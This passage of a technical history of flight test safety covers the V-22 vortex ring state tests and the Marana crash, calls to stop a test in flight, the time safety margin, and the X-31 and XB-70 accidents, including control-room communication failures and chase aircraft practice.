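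*Dispelling the Myth of the MV-22* (Gross, 2004) gives the fullest account of the descent tests. Lt. Col. Kevin Gross was the government's flight test director for the aircraft from 2002 to 2004. Boeing pilot Tom Macdonald flew every test point. He held a constant airspeed through each descent and increased the sink rate in steps of 500 feet per minute, while the team checked stability, handling and recovery. The tests took place between 8,000 and 7,000 feet, and the aircraft had to recover well above 3,500 feet over the ground. Ordinary airspeed indicators are unreliable below about 40 knots, so the team fitted an ultrasonic sensor that worked down to 10 knots.

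The campaign took 62 flights and 104 flight hours, less than 3% of the hours the V-22 had flown by the end of 2000. The aircraft rolled off 12 times, eight to the right and four to the left, and the crew could not predict which way it would roll. Vibration and noise only sometimes increased slightly beforehand. The pilot tilted the rotors forward for two seconds to move them into clean air. This worked immediately, though the aircraft still needed height to recover.

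The team concluded that vortex ring state would not occur above 40 knots at any sink rate. Below that speed, the boundary was far beyond the existing limit of 800 feet per minute. Paul Lewis of Flightglobal reports one entry at 16 knots and 2,000 feet per minute, two and a half times the limit. NAVAIR kept the 800-foot-per-minute limit below 40 knots and let it rise linearly to 1,600 feet per minute at 80 knots.

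In nearly all accounts of the Marana crash, the pilot's control inputs helped start the roll, but Gross reports that roll-offs in the tests required an almost steady descent and that maneuvering tended to delay or prevent them. The pilot's inputs may have mattered less than investigators thought, or they may have had a different effect in another aircraft's wake. Investigators could not completely rule out wake turbulence, because other V-22s had rolled unexpectedly in formation during the evaluation.

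Engineers added a red mark at the limit on the descent display, a red "sink" message and a voice that repeats "sink rate". The Marine Corps' aviation chief had predicted in July 2000 that such a warning would be very hard to develop. The warning sounds when the aircraft exceeds the limit, before vortex ring state is close, which gives pilots time to react. But pilots still have to obey it, so Gross's claim that the fleet would "never" encounter vortex ring state again was too confident.

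### Whether obeying the limit would have been enough

The program's main defense was that the crew had exceeded a limit that would have kept it safe. Lt. Gen. Fred McCorkle, the aviation chief, made this argument at a briefing (DoD, 2000). The two aircraft in the landing formation began their final descent about 2,000 feet too high, with an unexpected tailwind, and the lead crew continued instead of going around. The second crew followed and was descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute when it lost control. McCorkle added that any helicopter can enter vortex ring state.

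The later tests support the physical part of this defense. Descending at 800 feet per minute, the aircraft would almost certainly have stayed clear of vortex ring state. The pilots also had some reason to know this limit, because Marine helicopter students learn the same one, and the panel concluded that both crews had flown in a way inconsistent with the risk. DVIDS, the military's media service, reported that the Marine Corps suspended the lead aircraft's pilots as aircraft commanders for six months.

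The limit was a poor safeguard. Because of a wording error, the flight manual did not explain vortex ring state. It put the warning in a section on a different problem, in which the engines lack the power to hold height. The Navy calls that problem "settling with power" and calls vortex ring state "power settling", while the Army reverses the terms. The NAVAIR engineer who wrote the warning had trained as an Army pilot. Three of the four pilots came from the CH-53 helicopter, whose manual gave no specific limit.

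Both crews exceeded the limit on the same approach, which suggests they saw it as a cautious guideline. Even McCorkle thought the aircraft was "still okay" descending at 1,800 feet per minute, more than twice the limit. The pilot of the second aircraft was probably watching the lead aircraft in the dark, and his airspeed indicator was least reliable when he most needed it. The safeguard relied on a busy crew to obey the limit without knowing that exceeding it could turn the aircraft over.

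Any helicopter can enter vortex ring state, but the V-22's side-by-side rotors turned what might have been a hard landing into a roll at 300 feet. In fairness to NAVAIR, testers had rarely explored this condition in other military helicopters either. The V-22's makers were following common practice, even though their aircraft was unusual.

Lt. Col. Jim Schafer, who was flying one of two V-22s behind the landing pair, thought the approach was too high but kept radio silence. In *The long lonely battle to vindicate two dishonored military pioneers* (Marine Corps Times, 2016), he said the test team had felt pressure to meet unrealistic deadlines and report favorably. He was speaking 16 years later and still felt guilty about not calling the crew off, so his account alone would be limited evidence. It is more credible because GAO found at the time that managers had cut tests to save time and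 money.

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, a retired Marine, reviewed the case and in 2016 rejected the Marine Corps' statement that the pilots' drive to complete the mission had been the "fatal factor". POGO's *Pilots officially cleared of responsibility in V-22 crash* quotes his conclusion that deficiencies in development, engineering and safety had probably contributed, though he accepted that human factors also played a part. His view fits the evidence better than the original statement, because both the crew's mistake and the missing tests are needed to explain the crash.

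GAO found in December 2025 that the rates of serious Marine Corps and Air Force V-22 accidents had risen in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, above the average for the previous eight years. The increase is a good reason to reconsider the risks officials had already accepted, although it does not show which risks they had underestimated.

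## Stopping a test in flight, and the X-31 crash of 1995

At Marana, a V-22 pilot had doubts about the landing but did not call it off. Test teams try to prevent this by agreeing before takeoff on a few words that end a maneuver and on the measurements that should prompt someone to say them. The words help only if somebody recognizes the danger while the crew can still act. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center (now Armstrong) lost an X-31 research jet on January 19, 1995. Its team already had the information that could have saved the aircraft, but different people held different parts of it, and nobody called a halt.

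### The control room

A test aircraft radios its measurements to a control room, where engineers watch them on charts and screens, usually with a delay of well under a second. *Flight Test Safety Fact 24-07* (2024), from the Flight Test Safety Committee, reproduces David Webber's slides showing the layout of the X-31 control room. Webber was an X-31 test conductor and was taking notes in the room on the day of the crash. The test conductor worked beside a notetaker and a senior operations representative. Project managers, the customer for the data, and engineers for propulsion, structures, flight controls and other systems also sat in the room.

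Normally only the test conductor talks to the pilot, while the engineers use an intercom that the pilot does not hear. This spares a busy pilot from sorting through several voices, but an engineer's warning reaches the pilot only if the conductor believes it and has time to pass it on.

Before the flight, the team chooses which measurements to watch and sets a limit for each. Safety-of-flight parameters, such as hydraulic pressure or engine temperature, matter from takeoff to landing, while safety-of-test parameters matter only during particular test points. In a flutter test, for example, engineers watch how quickly the wing stops vibrating after a disturbance, because if the vibration dies out more slowly at each higher speed, it may soon start to grow.

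Teams usually stop testing and bring the aircraft back if they lose a safety-of-flight parameter that has no accepted backup. If they lose a safety-of-test parameter, the crew skips the points that need it and can fly the others. If the whole radio link drops during a hazardous maneuver, the pilot breaks off the maneuver because nobody on the ground can monitor the aircraft's condition any more. Teams write these rules in advance because people are tempted during a flight to finish a point when everything looked fine ten seconds earlier.

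A plausible but false sensor reading is harder to notice than a missing one, because engineers will catch it only if they are watching the data and compare the reading with something else. NASA slides describe another accident in which control room staff were not monitoring the flight during a critical phase and did not coordinate with the crew about the aircraft's center of gravity.

### One test point from start to finish

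The X-31's last flight consisted of parameter identification points, which engineers use to measure how an aircraft responds to its controls. The pilot flies to the altitude, speed and angle listed on a test card and reports being ready. The conductor checks that the engineers are receiving good data and have no unresolved objections from the previous point, then clears the pilot to begin.

The pilot counts down and performs a "doublet", moving the stick one way, then equally far the other way, then back to the center. The aircraft rocks and settles while instruments record the motion. The maneuver takes a few seconds. Engineers then compare the response with their prediction, and the conductor either clears the next point or tells the pilot to wait.

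In envelope expansion, the wait after each test point is an important safeguard, because a small disagreement with the prediction may be the only warning before a large one. On a routine flight, the same wait can seem like a formality. The test conductor has a reason to shorten it when fuel is running down and several points remain.

### Knock-it-off, terminate and abort

The main definitions come from the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a manual of flying rules that applies to training and to many activities at Edwards.

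| | Knock-it-off | Terminate |
|---|---|---|
| When to call it | Safety is at stake, or the whole exercise has met its aims or cannot meet them | Safety is not at stake, but one engagement has finished or reached a limit |
| Who must stop | All participating aircraft | Participants within 5 nautical miles, as the call specifies |
| Reply | Crews or flight leaders answer by call sign | None required in a large exercise |
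| Next step | Separate, go to a safe altitude and deal with the problem | Separate and go to a safe altitude |
| Restart | Verbal clearance from the flight lead, mission commander or exercise director | No separate clearance rule |

The reasons for a knock-it-off call include bad weather, a malfunction, an unexpected aircraft and a dangerous situation that is still developing. They also include loss of situational awareness, meaning that a crew no longer understands what is happening around it. A confused pilot can therefore stop a test without first identifying a hazard.

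The Air Force lists these reasons without limiting who may make the call. The U.S. Navy training text *Air Combat Maneuvering* (1998) explicitly lets anyone call a knock-it-off for safety. Everyone must obey first and discuss it afterward, which makes sense because a false alarm usually only uses extra fuel and means repeating a maneuver.

The services don't always use "knock-it-off" and "terminate" in the same way. The U.S. Navy's *Knock-it-Off (KIO)/Terminate*, which cites the Air Force rules, calls for a knock-it-off when an aircraft approaches an area boundary. The Air Force's 2022 manual makes crossing a boundary a reason to terminate. A mixed team would need to agree on which call to use in the preflight briefing.

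"Abort" has an even less fixed meaning. The Air Force manual's stop procedures cover only the other two calls, and elsewhere the manual uses "aborts" for a routine combat maneuver. The U.S. Air Force's *Flight Test Operations Procedures* (2022) has a section on takeoff aborts. Test crews commonly use the word to mean "abandon this maneuver now and recover", but a team that wants that meaning has to specify it in the briefing.

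All of these calls depend on the pilot, because the control room can tell a pilot to stop but cannot move the controls. The U.S. Air Force makes the pilot in command responsible for the safe operation of the aircraft, regardless of rank, so a pilot hardly needs the control room's permission to stop. Restarting takes more authority than stopping, particularly in testing, where only the officer who approved the test or someone more senior can restart it after a suspension for safety.

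### When a call from the ground comes too late

In a dive, a stop call can take longer than the time available to make it. Testers measure the available time as the time safety margin, which is how long the pilot could delay the planned recovery and still miss the ground. Demsher describes it as an accepted measure of the risk of hitting the ground in descending or diving tests.

A simple version assumes constant speed and a steady pull:

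height lost in the pull-out = (V² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

time safety margin = (H − height lost) / (V sin γ)

V is the speed, γ is the dive angle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the pull in multiples of g, and H is the height above the ground at which the pilot plans to start recovering.

Suppose a jet is diving at 800 feet per second (474 knots), and the pilot plans to start a 4 g recovery at 5,000 feet but misses that height. A pilot who notices immediately might need one second to react, and the aircraft might need another to reach 4 g. If the pilot does not notice, an engineer might take 1.5 seconds to see the problem and half a second to speak, and the warning might take another second to reach the pilot through the test conductor. With the two seconds for the pilot to react and the aircraft to reach 4 g, the total delay is five seconds.

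| | 45-degree dive | 60-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of descent | 566 feet per second | 693 feet per second |
| Height lost in the pull-out | 1,850 feet | 3,060 feet |
| Time safety margin | 5.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Clearance if the pilot notices (2-second delay) | 2,020 feet | 550 feet |
| Clearance if the ground calls (5-second delay) | 320 feet | None; the aircraft hits the ground |

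In the 60-degree dive, an engineer would have to begin reacting at about 6,500 feet, before the pilot has missed anything. Watching more carefully will not help, so the team has to plan a higher recovery or a shallower dive, or give the engineer an earlier limit. The control room had just as little time to react when SpaceShipTwo broke up.

The U.S. Air Force also has a rule of thumb for ordinary low flying that pilots can apply mentally. Below 5,000 feet, the maximum dive angle in degrees is 1% of the height in feet, up to 45 degrees. An aircraft may therefore dive at up to 40 degrees at 4,000 feet and 30 degrees at 3,000 feet. At the speed and pull in the example, the margin stays fairly steady at about five seconds (4.9 and 5.3 seconds respectively). But the margin depends heavily on speed, and at 1,000 feet per second it falls to 2.6 seconds at 4,000 feet.

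Test dives that the standard manuals don't cover need their own planning. Demsher warns boards not to rely on the margin alone, because its value depends on the assumptions behind it. The example assumes a constant speed, for instance, which is optimistic because an aircraft in a steep dive tends to accelerate. The safety review board has to validate the model and the planned recovery. In a changing maneuver, the board can also consider how quickly the margin is shrinking.

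### Stopping a flight without the pilot's agreement

A range safety officer can end some uncrewed flights without asking the people who own the vehicle. The vehicle carries a flight termination system, which might shut down the engine, open a parachute or destroy the vehicle on command. During the flight, the officer compares the vehicle's position and predicted impact point with boundaries drawn beforehand. If the vehicle is about to endanger people outside those boundaries, the officer sends the command, even if that destroys the program's only vehicle.

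The officer's authority comes from the range commander, who is responsible for public safety, and not from the program. According to Demsher, military ranges also generally assess risk separately from the test wing's safety board. If a range rates a test by one of the wing's units as riskier than the board did, the team must notify the board and the officer approving the test. Remotely operated aircraft may not need a termination system if they cannot leave the controlled airspace over the range's land or endanger anyone within it.

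The range safety officer's independence is limited at Edwards, where the wing commander who approves high-risk tests also accepts the risk to the public on the range. In those tests, the officer works for the person who approved the flight. Boundaries agreed on beforehand probably protect the officer's independence more than the reporting line does, because the officer does not have to argue about them during the flight.

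A termination system of this kind would endanger the crew of a piloted aircraft, but a crew can shut off software without destroying the aircraft. The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the Air Force Test Pilot School, carried safety pilots who could disengage its machine-learning software and fly the jet themselves. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the software flew the X-62A on 21 flights, some of them dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran the program, reported in April 2024 that the safety pilots never had to disengage the software during the dogfights.

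This is encouraging, but it does not show that a safety pilot could always intervene in time. DARPA also reported that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot needs most of that time just to react, so the team would have had to set the minimum distance in advance and rely on the safety pilot only for slower problems.

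### The X-31 and its air-data probe

The X-31 was an American-German jet for testing maneuvers at very high angles of attack, with the nose pointing far above the direction of flight. Three paddles in the exhaust steered the engine's thrust, and computers translated the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. DARPA and the German defense ministry paid for the two aircraft.

The computers needed the airspeed to calculate how far to move the control surfaces, because a movement large enough to have much effect at low speed can throw the aircraft out of control at high speed. Both of the X-31's air data computers got their pressure measurements from a single probe on the nose.

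In 1993 the team replaced the original heated probe with an unheated Kiel probe, whose shrouded tip measured more accurately at high angles of attack. According to NASA's program history, *Flying Beyond the Stall*, the engineers did not want to wait for a manufacturer to build a heated version. A Dryden spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that researchers had thought heating was unnecessary in the desert. Both reasons may be true. Nobody on the team knew that the new probe's shape made it more likely to ice up.

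*Breaking the mishap chain* (Merlin, Bendrick and Holland, 2012) describes several failures to tell people that the probe had no heater. An engineer drafted a notice about the new probe, but it was lost before publication, and investigators later found it on the engineer's computer. The work order included disabling the heater's circuit breaker but not labeling the cockpit switch as inoperative. At the time of the crash, four of the five active X-31 pilots thought the heater worked.

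One of the four was Karl-Heinz Lang, a German test pilot who had flown the X-31 more than 100 times. According to NASA's history, he had been specifically briefed about the change. The crew chief also said he had told Lang before the flight that the heater was inoperative, but Lang denied being told. Either way, a label on the switch would have reminded him when he reached for it.

### What the pilot, control room and chase knew

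The flight on January 19 was the aircraft's third of the day and the last one planned. The team had meant to fly this low-risk mission at 28,000 feet. Because of cloud, Lang and the test conductor moved it lower after engineers agreed that anything above 20,000 feet would do. Dana Purifoy followed in an F/A-18 chase aircraft.

| Time or stage | Lang | Control room | Purifoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1:50 p.m., four minutes after takeoff | Flew test points at 20,000 to 24,000 feet; saw cloud at about 23,000 feet and no clear horizon | Knew the test altitude was lower because of cloud | Saw moisture condensing at the X-31's wingtips |
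| Lang switches on the probe heater | Believed it worked; asked for a reminder to turn it off | An engineer said it was not connected; the conductor did not tell Lang | Could not hear Lang over the intercom |
| Airspeed reads 207 knots at 20 degrees angle of attack | Read it aloud and continued | Engineers saw a discrepancy but did not tell the whole room | Could not hear the reading |
| The flutter test box does not respond | Said that it did nothing | Displays showed more than 200 knots, the speed above which the box would not work | Could not hear this |
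| Checklist before landing | Chose to leave the heater on, then heard that it might not be hooked up | Conductor passed on the doubt | Was rejoining the X-31 |
| Two to four seconds after Lang's reply | Heard a warning tone; the nose pitched up | Had no time to help | Saw the pitch-up, his first sign of trouble |
| Ten seconds after the tone, at about 2:29 p.m. | Ejected with the nose 20 degrees past vertical | Learned of the ejection from Purifoy | Reported the ejection and a good parachute |

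The correct airspeed reading at 20 degrees would have been about 135 to 140 knots, so the display was roughly 70 knots too high. It later read far too low. An airspeed system subtracts the outside air pressure from the pressure inside the forward-facing probe. If ice traps old, high pressure in the probe, the reading stays high as the aircraft slows. When the aircraft descends, the outside pressure rises, the difference shrinks and the reading falls. The ice only partly blocked this probe, but the same mechanism would explain both errors.

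The falling airspeed reading may also have reassured Lang, since it seemed to show that the heater was clearing the ice. But the reading fell to between 48 and 100 knots while the aircraft was flying at about 170. A given movement of a control surface produces about three times as much force at 170 knots as at 100, and more than twelve times as much as at 48. The computers were moving the control surfaces by the large amounts a very slow aircraft would need, and the X-31 overreacted until it went out of control.

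The warning tone came four seconds after Lang's last reply according to Merlin and colleagues, or two seconds according to NASA's history. Either way, the conductor's message came too late to be useful. Lang injured his back on landing because his small parachute came down fast. The ice melted as the empty aircraft fell, and its flight controls were working again by the time it hit the ground, within a quarter mile of an occupied house.

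### Why nobody called a halt

The team's official philosophy was that anyone could speak freely at any time, but Webber's account shows that this didn't guarantee information would be passed on promptly. The systems engineer knew the heater was not connected, but the test conductor was fairly new to the program and needed convincing before he passed on what seemed to be wrong information. Webber sat between them and was younger than the conductor. Merlin and colleagues add that the conductor was busy with a test point. These explanations fit together, since a busy person is more likely to put off a message that seems doubtful.

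Bad audio made the situation worse. Chief engineer John Bosworth had so much static at his station that he could not make out what Lang was saying. According to Levine's *X-31's loss*, Bosworth later said he should have called for a "stand-by", a pause in which everyone could state clearly what was happening. The team had switched off the relay of Lang's intercom to the chase aircraft because it was also causing distracting static, so Purifoy heard only the control room's side of the conversation.

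The live limits did not help either, because an airspeed of 207 knots was reasonable by itself and impossible only at that angle of attack and power setting. The flight manual did not list which combinations of the three were normal, and NASA's mishap board found the control room "not prepared to monitor, recognize, and respond" to failing air data. A preset limit of, say, 20 knots on the difference between displayed and expected airspeed would have caught the error with about 50 knots to spare. Lang also had a standby airspeed indicator with its own probe, but it was near his right knee and he never checked it.

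The mission rules prohibited flight in cloud or precipitation but had no separate rule about icing conditions, so Lang's suspicion of ice did not automatically end the test. Under the Air Force's current rules for knock-it-off calls, an airspeed the crew could not explain would arguably have been enough to stop the test. Those rules are for a different kind of flying, but the principle would have suited this flight well.

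Lang had already finished the test points and was flying home when he lost control, so stopping the test alone would not have saved the aircraft. Descending, which is often a sensible response to a problem, lowered the false airspeed reading further. He needed to select R3, a backup mode that ignored the air data and used fixed settings. He could have done this at any time before losing control by lifting a guard and pressing a button.

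Early in the program, pilots had landed safely in R3 several times after the computers flagged a fault. But the team had no written procedure for using R3 without an alert, and pilots normally discussed such a change with the control room first. A pause would have helped mainly by giving someone time to connect the ice, the airspeed and the backup mode. According to Webber's slides, the time available was two minutes, which is plenty for pressing a button but not long for working out a failure that nobody has practiced.

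### How earlier hazard analyses treated air-data failure

In its 1989 hazard analysis, the X-31's manufacturer, Rockwell, listed a blocked probe as a possible cause of lost airspeed data and rated the hazard critical, one level below catastrophic. The analysts assumed that the system would switch to a backup mode and that the aircraft would then fly somewhat less well. In 1992 a NASA study made much the same assumption and lowered the hazard to an "accepted risk".

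The assumption was wrong because the flight control system could detect bad air data only when its two air data computers disagreed, and a blocked probe gave both the same false pressure. If each computer failed independently once in 10,000 flights, both would fail on the same flight only once in 100 million. But if the probe they shared iced up once in 10,000 flights, the second computer would give no protection against that failure.

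Before the first flight, engineers fed false pressures into a simulator, and the simulated aircraft pitched out of control. They thought that only something sudden, like a bird hitting the probe, could cause such a failure, and that the pilot would then have time to select R3, so they did not file a problem report. Nobody checked this conclusion with the flight operations staff at Dryden or corrected the earlier analysis. Icing seemed irrelevant while the aircraft had a heated probe and stayed out of cloud.

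The team should have reconsidered the hazard when the probe was replaced in 1993, but it did not update the hazard analysis. Merlin and colleagues count about 150 uneventful flights with the new probe before the accident, while Webber gives about 300, perhaps because he included both aircraft. Even 300 flights would provide little evidence about icing if nearly all of them took place in dry desert air.

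The mishap board found that inadequate safety analyses were the root cause of the accident, according to Aviation Week's *X-31 Board Cites Safety Analyses, But Not All Agree*. Several members of the test team thought the board should have put more emphasis on the decision to continue testing with suspected ice and an airspeed error of 70 knots. NASA pilot Rogers Smith told other test pilots in 1996 to speak up and stop the test when something did not make sense.

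A correct analysis would have identified R3 as the emergency response and given the team a reason to practice it. But Smith's rule could have worked even with a faulty analysis, because people only have to notice that they don't understand something. That makes it the better protection against unlisted hazards, as long as someone uses the pause to find the cause.

### What NASA changed

The board recommended a new safety analysis to look for single failures that could destroy the aircraft. It also recommended a reliable way to issue temporary procedures, an audit of cockpit switches and labels, system safety training for the whole team, and a slower parachute.

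The Pentagon had approved the second X-31 for the Paris Air Show that June, so the team had a deadline for fixing it. Engineers fitted a heated Kiel probe and programmed the computers to request a backup mode when data from a single source looked wrong. They moved the standby airspeed display to where the pilot normally looks. They repaired the intercom relay so chase pilots could hear both sides of the conversation during practice flights.

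The team would not have its normal control room at the Paris air show, so it wrote simple emergency procedures that pilots could start immediately, let them select the backup modes without discussing it first, and rehearsed with a silent control room. The second X-31 flew at the show less than five months after the crash.

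## Chase aircraft as safeguard and hazard

A chase aircraft accompanies a test aircraft so that its crew can watch for trouble, warn the test pilot and help in an emergency. Dana Purifoy was doing this job when the X-31 went out of control, but he could hear only the control room's side of the conversation. A chase aircraft can also collide with the aircraft it is protecting. In June 1966, when no test was under way, an F-104 fighter flying beside the XB-70 bomber prototype collided with it, and two pilots died.

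### What a chase crew can see and do

Telemetry transmits only what the aircraft's sensors measure. It may show falling hydraulic pressure, but usually not fluid streaming from under a panel, a loose panel or a bent landing gear door. In *Safety Chase Flights*, Norvin Evans, who tested F-104s at Edwards from 1956, describes the chase pilot as "an extra pair of expert eyes".

The chase pilot has to know what the test aircraft normally looks like. Many aircraft drain some fluid overboard, and a pilot who doesn't know where could mistake a drain for a leak. *Experimental and Engineering Test Operations*, a set of company rules published by the Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP), requires chase pilots to walk around the aircraft beforehand and learn its drains, vents, fuel dump ports and likely failure areas. It doesn't require them to be qualified to fly the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force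 wants chase crews to help inspect aircraft that carry external test items, and to notice even scratches, so that they can recognize new damage in the air.

A chase aircraft holding a steady position alongside the test aircraft is flying at the same speed, so its airspeed indicator provides a rough independent check on the test aircraft's reading. This might have exposed the X-31's airspeed error of about 70 knots if Purifoy had heard the chase pilot read out the speed.

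Edwards Air Force Base's *Test Control and Conduct* (2019) also makes the chase pilot responsible for clearing the airspace, inspecting the test aircraft between test points and assisting in an emergency. A chase pilot can fly alongside a damaged aircraft to the runway, reading out height and speed to a pilot who no longer trusts the instruments. If a test needs chase for the landing, the Air Force requires the chase crew to carry enough fuel to follow the test aircraft down and then make another approach.

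The Air Force recommends that crews respond to a crash by marking the last known position, setting their transponders to the emergency code and reporting the location. They should stay above the height where they last saw a parachute until they locate the survivor.

The accidents that chase crews prevent are hard to count. When a chase pilot spots a leak and the aircraft lands safely, there is no crash to investigate, so accident reports understate the benefit. In the X-31 and XB-70 accidents, the crews flying alongside could help only with escape and rescue.

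A chase pilot can normally stop a test only by talking. Remotely piloted aircraft at Edwards are an exception, because the chase crew may take control of the vehicle for safety reasons without the control room's agreement.

### Positions, distances and radio calls

The Air Force distinguishes four kinds of chase.

| Kind | Position | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety chase | Visual formation, wherever the crew can best watch the test | Check the aircraft, its limits and nearby traffic |
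| Area chase | Anywhere in the test area from which it can rejoin quickly | Stay in radio contact and be ready to help |
| Photo chase | Wherever the camera needs to be | Keep the agreed minimum distance |
| Instructor chase | Close or route formation | Judge the other pilot's flying |

During test maneuvers, chase pilots may normally fly no closer than route formation, which is looser than close formation. Cargo and bomber aircraft flying chase generally have to stay at least 200 feet away. For a remotely piloted aircraft, the review boards approve a minimum distance. The 96th Test Wing in Florida tells chase pilots to avoid a 30-degree cone behind and below the test aircraft, in case a weapon comes off by accident.

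A simple calculation shows why the distance matters. Suppose a pilot flying beside another aircraft lets one wing drop by one degree toward it without noticing. The sideways acceleration is

a = g tan 1° ≈ 0.56 feet per second squared

and, if nobody corrects the error, the time needed to close a gap of d feet is

t = √(2d / a)

A 10-foot gap closes in about 6 seconds and a 200-foot gap in about 27. Six seconds is enough time for a pilot watching the other aircraft to react, but it may not be enough for one who has looked away to find distant traffic.

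Chase crews must warn the test pilot immediately of any significant deviation from the planned maneuver, and they relay every terminate, abort and knock-it-off call. They end the test if they lose radio contact or, except in area chase, lose sight of the test aircraft. They remain responsible for avoiding a collision after the test stops.

### Who decides whether a test needs chase

In the Air Force, either the safety review board or the authority responsible for the flight can require a chase aircraft. The 96th Test Wing requires one whenever a fighter drops live weapons, and for flights below 3,000 feet that exceed 600 knots or 6 g. Commanders can also require one for any other flight they consider unusually hazardous. A team needs specific approval to fly without a required chase aircraft.

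*Chase Aircraft and Helicopter Usage Criteria During RDT&E*, another company procedure published by SETP, requires a chase aircraft for the first flight of a new model and normally requires one for spins, flutter tests and envelope expansion. The program manager and project pilot decide about individual flights, but the chief test pilot must agree. If the only concern is that a busy pilot might miss other traffic, an observer on board with an equally good view may be enough.

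These rules determine whether a chase aircraft will be present, but they do not ensure that its crew will see anything useful. SpaceShipTwo's chase plane, for example, could not get near the altitude at which the vehicle broke up. A board that counts chase as a control should therefore ask what the crew will be able to see at each hazardous test point.

### The XB-70 formation of June 8, 1966

The XB-70 had six engines, was 189 feet long and could fly at Mach 3. The government had canceled production, and the two prototypes were gathering data for future supersonic aircraft. NASA was about to start its own research flights in the second prototype and had chosen its chief research pilot, Joe Walker, to fly it. According to The X-Hunters' *Midair! Midair!*, his first flight in the bomber was two days away.

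General Electric, which made the XB-70's engines, wanted publicity photographs of the bomber flying in formation with other aircraft that used its engines, to be taken after a scheduled test. That morning Al White and Maj. Carl Cross finished the day's testing in the XB-70, 12 airspeed calibration runs and a supersonic run, before the other aircraft joined them. The stated reasons for the other flights, as Merlin and colleagues describe them, gave little indication that the aircraft were there for publicity photographs.

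| Aircraft | Crew | Place in formation | Reason for the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-104N | Joe Walker, NASA | Just off the right wing | Walker scheduled it as chase; his superiors did not know about the photographs |
| YF-5A | John Fritz, General Electric's chief test pilot | Outside Walker | Officially engine restart tests, which Fritz never performed |
| F-4B | Cmdr. Jerome Skyrud, Navy, and E. J. Black | Off the left wing | The Navy approved routine training in support of what it assumed was an approved Air Force mission |
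| T-38A | Capt. Peter Hoag and Col. Joseph Cotton, Air Force | Outside the F-4B | Already scheduled as chase for the XB-70 |
| Learjet | Clay Lacy, with photographers | About 600 feet away | General Electric chartered it |

Walker had flown chase for the XB-70 at least nine times, but he did no chase work during that morning's test. So the accident was only loosely a chase accident, although it involved a chase pilot and the skills of chase flying.

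Fritz briefed the formation the day before but gave no specific separation distances. White and Skyrud did not attend, and Fritz briefed Lacy shortly before takeoff. Nobody named a formation commander, although Cotton considered himself in charge.

Cloud soon forced the formation to move east, climb from 20,000 to 25,000 feet and fly a shorter circuit than planned. The Learjet did not have the same type of radio as the military aircraft, so a controller on the ground had to relay messages. After the planned 30 minutes, Lacy asked for 15 more. The other pilots checked their fuel and agreed to stay. At one point Walker told Cotton, "I need another set of hands here, Joe."

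### The collision and the role of the wake

At 9:26 a.m. the left side of the F-104's tail struck the underside of the XB-70's right wingtip. The fighter pitched up through the wingtip, rolled over the bomber and tore off both of its vertical tails, and Walker died instantly.

The XB-70 flew straight and level for 16 seconds. Cotton, in the T-38, told the crew that the tails were gone, but added, "Now you're looking good." The bomber then rolled to the right and entered an inverted spiral, and Cotton and others shouted at the crew to bail out. White caught his arm in the closing doors of his escape capsule, but he ejected and survived a 45 g landing. Cross's seat apparently failed to retract into its capsule, and he died in the crash.

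The accident board concluded that the bomber's wake became a contributory factor only after the F-104's tail was so close that a collision was imminent. A small, unintended movement of the controls most likely brought it that close. A caption on NASA's *June 8, 1966* page puts the wake first, with vortices from the bomber's wingtip catching the F-104, which then collided with the bomber.

In the board's account, the main problem was the spacing between the aircraft, not a wake hazard that the pilots had underestimated and that pulled in an aircraft from a safe distance. Evidence about what Walker could see supports this account. According to an Air Force summary report relayed by the Super Sabre Society, he could have seen the bomber's wing only by looking back uncomfortably over his left shoulder. He probably held position by watching the fuselage, which would have given him little sense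 of the gap between his tail and the wingtip. Merlin and colleagues note that the wake made it difficult to hold a safe position, so it could still have mattered earlier.

Walker may also have been distracted by looking for a B-58 bomber. Controllers had just reported that it would pass 5,000 feet overhead, and several pilots said they could see its trail, but Walker did not report seeing it.

### Who approved the flight

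The only recorded refusal came from a North American Aviation official, who turned down the request because the test schedule was tight, not because of safety concerns. The company relented after Fritz and the XB-70 test director, Cotton, lobbied it. Cotton's superior, Col. Albert Cate, then approved the flight, but nobody sought permission from higher headquarters, although the usual procedure required it.

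Two other people could have intervened. Col. James Smith, the head of public affairs at Edwards, heard about the formation shortly before the flight but dropped the matter when he learned Cate had approved it. John McCollom, the XB-70 program director, was the highest-ranking Air Force official at the briefing and had the power to cancel the formation, but he raised no objection.

Merlin and colleagues describe a series of permissions and a briefing, but no independent examination of the formation's hazards. Each permission made the next easier to give. Smith relied on Cate's approval, and the Navy relied on an approval that it assumed the Air Force had given.

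In a memorandum that August, Air Force Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the flight would not have happened if Cotton, Cate, Smith or McCollom had acted differently. He thought they had "acted in ignorance of prescribed procedures" rather than deliberately broken them. The Air Force removed Cate from his post and reprimanded the other three in writing. According to a more cynical account on the website Check-Six, the Air Force "needed to hang someone" and these four were the most available. They were easier to punish than Fritz, who worked for General Electric, but Cate and McCollom did have the authority to stop the flight.

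Merlin and colleagues believe that higher headquarters would "almost certainly" have refused permission. This is plausible but can't be verified, and headquarters might only have asked for wider spacing. A proper request would at least have had to include the purpose of the whole formation, which the separate arrangements for training, chase and engine tests had obscured.

### Collision risk in hazard analysis today

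Current Air Force rules address several of the 1966 failures. The chase briefing must cover minimum distances, positions and radio calls, and the 96th Test Wing wants chase procedures written into the safety documents and test cards. Show formations need approval from Air Force headquarters. But pilots on briefed photo flights may fly closer than route formation, so the safety of these flights depends heavily on the distance the crews agree on beforehand.

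A possible collision between a test aircraft and its chase does not automatically get its own hazard worksheet. Formation flying is ordinary work for test pilots, and Edwards trains them for it. *Edwards AFB Test Pilots Train for Photo Chase Missions* (Schannuth, 2024) shows one of these training flights. However, a team should probably write a worksheet if the test makes formation flying more dangerous, for example because the aircraft has an unusually strong wake or might depart from controlled flight.

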